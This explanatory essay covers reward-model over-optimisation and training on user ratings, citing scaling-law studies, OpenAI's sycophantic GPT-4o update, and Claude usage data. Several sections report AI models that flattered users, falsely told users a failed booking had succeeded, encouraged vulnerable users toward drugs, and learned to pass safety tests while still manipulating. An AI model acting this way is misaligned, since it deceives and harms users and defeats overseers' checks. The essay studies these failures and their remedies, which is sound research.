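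The standard measurement of this effect comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Paying people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so a large reward model stood in for them. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the team trained smaller reward models. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one. As the small models' scores rose, the large model's score at first rose too, then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the large model's score:

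best-of-n sampling: score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: score = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the small reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and quality peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, quality would peak with the best of about 150 answers. With the best of 60,000, about a third of the gain would be lost. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results with 60,000.

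Independent, normally distributed noise in the reward model's scores would make the gain smaller than the scores predict, but would never make answers worse. Quality did fall, so the small reward models must have made another kind of error, perhaps overvaluing some unusual answers, as in the example above.

Larger reward models and more comparisons postponed or reduced the damage. The distance penalty did little more than stopping training early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted it well.

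More data helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons M and the permitted KL divergence K roughly as follows:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

If K is not the limit, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 35%, because log M rises from 6.9 to 12.6. Letting the model move further than the data support brings no extra gain and risks over-optimisation. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the experiments.

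All these experiments used an AI model's judgement as the true score. They are good evidence that a system trained on an imperfect copy of a judge can end up displeasing that judge. They can't detect cases where the judge is pleased but shouldn't be, which are the greater worry when the judges are users.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

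OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Its fuller follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, because people give it to both correct answers and answers that agree with them.

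Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a weak check on the training because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If people enjoy flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and the model will then appear to have improved in a trial based on their ratings. Only the expert testers were in a position to notice this, because they were asking whether the model behaved as it should.

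How much the thumbs ratings contributed is uncertain. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent information, and neither account describes an experiment that removed only the ratings.

### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied the effect of user ratings more directly, but used other language models to simulate the users. These models rated the answers, and the researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the results.

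In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users described a temptation such as taking drugs, and some rated the model highly for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users gave such ratings, the model learned to recognise and encourage those users while giving everyone else sensible advice.

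The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how common such people are. The background text also contained hints about who was gullible, which may have made them easier to spot than real users would be. But the result shows that ratings from a small minority can teach a model to harm that minority. Someone who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with these users, and average satisfaction would look excellent.

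### What Claude's users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues looked for related problems in real use. They had a language model classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of conversation that could lead people away from the truth or from their own values. Anthropic, which develops Claude, gives these rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe cases |
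|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that the user's colleagues are conspiring against them | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user relies on Claude to say who is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many personal decisions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

These are rates of potential harm, since a single conversation rarely shows what the user did next. They are also approximate. More than 95% of the classifications were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale had only four levels.

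The researchers then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations overall. This was true of all three kinds and consistent across subject areas. A developer who trained on these ratings alone could therefore make such conversations more common.

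Sharma and colleagues offer another explanation, that people may have a robust desire to defer. One of their invented test conversations makes this plausible. A tired user with a deadline, who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, asks Claude to decide what they should do next. One answer tells them to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives similar advice but leaves the decision to them. The researchers classified the first as supporting disempowerment, yet many people would reasonably prefer it. Users may have given some of the extra thumbs-up ratings for help of this kind, but that does little to defend an answer that confirms someone's belief in a conspiracy.

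Ratings fell well below the baseline when users appeared to have acted on Claude's guidance or adopted its value judgements in place of their own. But the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret, so low ratings were to be expected. More worryingly, people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above the baseline.

The ratings are also limited because they came only from people who chose to rate, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer. A reward model trained with more care may not favour the same answers as users do. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 test prompts, the share of disempowering answers neither rose nor fell much.

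### Changing what people want

In 2024 Micah Carroll and his colleagues proposed a formal way to study systems that can change what people want. An ordinary reward function stays fixed, whereas theirs depends on the person's current preferences, θ, which the system's actions can change:

total reward = r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) + …

θ₂ depends on θ₁ and a₁, and so on

If a system's early action makes the person rating it easier to please, every later reward goes up, so training favours that action even if nobody intended it. To judge whether the system did well, someone has to decide which of the person's preferences over time should count.

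Suppose two people let an assistant influence them. A woman wants to learn to write songs, and the assistant persuades her to be content with songs it generates. A boy dislikes reading, and the assistant gets him to love novels. The numbers are invented ratings, from 0 to 10, of how things turned out.

| Outcome | Judged by the preferences they started with | Judged by the preferences they ended with |
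|---|---|---|
| Either person, left alone | 5 | 5 |
| The woman gives up songwriting | 2 | 9 |
| The boy reads novels | 2 | 9 |

Both changes are acceptable when judged by final preferences, but not when judged by initial ones. If a change must be acceptable by both sets of preferences, neither is allowed, so the boy never learns to like books. Because the numbers are identical, no rule that uses only the numbers can accept one change and reject the other. Carroll and his colleagues compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and found a similar trade-off. Each definition either allowed influence that people might not want or was too cautious to be much use.

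The risks also depend on how far ahead a system plans. A system that maximises only the next rating gains nothing from making a person easier to please next month, but it also has no reason to avoid causing harm later, and it may still flatter people now.

*Constructive Alignment* suggests treating this as a problem of governing how preferences develop. Schools and public health campaigns already shape people's preferences deliberately, so avoiding all influence is neither possible nor clearly desirable. The paper proposes that a person's preferences should develop coherently, rest on accurate beliefs and be free of manipulation, and that the person should endorse them on reflection. This standard could distinguish the two cases above if, for instance, the assistant had falsely told the woman that she had no talent.

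A system's influence on people is hard to measure because someone it has thoroughly persuaded will probably endorse the result, as some of Claude's users with new false beliefs seem to have done. An observer can more easily check whether the person's beliefs are accurate, since that doesn't depend on the person's own judgment. But many changes of preference involve no false belief, and then the observer has to look at how the change came about. Asking people beforehand what kinds of influence they would accept might also help, although they could be wrong about what they would come to value.

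### Hindsight, longer surveys and reasons

If raters can't foresee the results of advice, developers can collect ratings after the results are known. For example, a user who is falsely told that a booking succeeded might give a thumbs-up at first and a thumbs-down on reaching the airport. Training on the later rating would remove most of the benefit of lying.

Waiting to see how advice turns out is slow, so in 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton tested simulating the outcome instead. Their chatbots advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Before rating the advice, raters saw a simulated account of what happened after someone followed it. Chatbots trained on these ratings served users' real goals better than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, including in evaluations by human participants.

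Simulated hindsight is promising for purchases, where buyers soon learn whether the product does what they needed, but less so for advice about leaving a partner, where the simulation would have to predict how the user's life would go. Real hindsight is also flawed, because people neglect how long an experience lasted when they look back on it, and those who have come to believe something false may stay satisfied indefinitely.

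In longer-term surveys, people report how a system has affected them over weeks or months instead of rating one answer. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but its two accounts contain no results. These surveys can reveal what early ratings miss. In the four-week chatbot trial, people at first found some versions more engaging, but the health questionnaires showed no benefit from those versions.

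A monthly survey gives one answer for the whole month. If someone had 60 conversations and is now slightly lonelier, the survey can't show which of them mattered, and training needs a score for each of the system's responses. Surveys are better suited to comparing two finished systems. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need about 6,400 people in each group (16 / 0.05²). That is feasible for a product with hundreds of millions of users if the company assigns people to the systems at random and most of them answer the survey.

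Asking raters for reasons gives more information per judgement. "I prefer B because it found the error in my sum" and "I prefer B because it agreed with me" are recorded the same way in a set of comparisons, but a developer would want to reward only the first. In 2022 Jérémy Scheurer and his colleagues had people write comments on a model's summaries, used the comments to produce improved versions and trained the model on those. About 100 comments were enough for a version of GPT-3 to summarise at roughly human level.

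Written comments take longer to collect than picks, and Lambert reports that developers don't use them much. Comments also depend on raters knowing why they preferred an answer. Few raters will write that an answer flattered them, and some may not have noticed that it did. Stated reasons are probably most reliable when another person can check them, as with the error in the sum.

### Keeping one measure out of training

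Developers can also keep a measure out of training and use it to check the result. During RLHF, engineers usually watch the reward and the distance from the original model. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that both can look fine while quality declines, and that only a separate evaluation will reveal the decline. In the three-answer example, average reward rose throughout, so a developer would have had to measure true quality to know when to stop.

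A measure held back from training is useful only if it doesn't share the faults of the training signal. OpenAI's trial with users did share them. It would have been more independent to have a panel of people who know what good advice looks like read the conversations, or to ask users a month later whether they regretted anything.

A measure also has to cover the failure it is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues trained models that became manipulative but often did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the models' scores on safety tests but barely reduced their harmful behaviour. The examples had taught the models to do well on the kind of question the tests contained. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

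Even an independent measure becomes less reliable if developers use it to choose between versions. Suppose a company trains 20 equally good versions and releases the one with the highest score on the reserved test. Random error alone will put that score about 1.9 standard errors above the version's true score on average. The company can correct for this by testing the chosen version again on new people, but if it keeps adjusting the system until the reserved score rises, that measure has become a training target too.

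OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour such as sycophancy even when the metrics look good, relying on testers' judgement if necessary. Testers are slow and can be wrong about what users need, but their judgement is still a useful check, partly because nobody has trained a model to please them.
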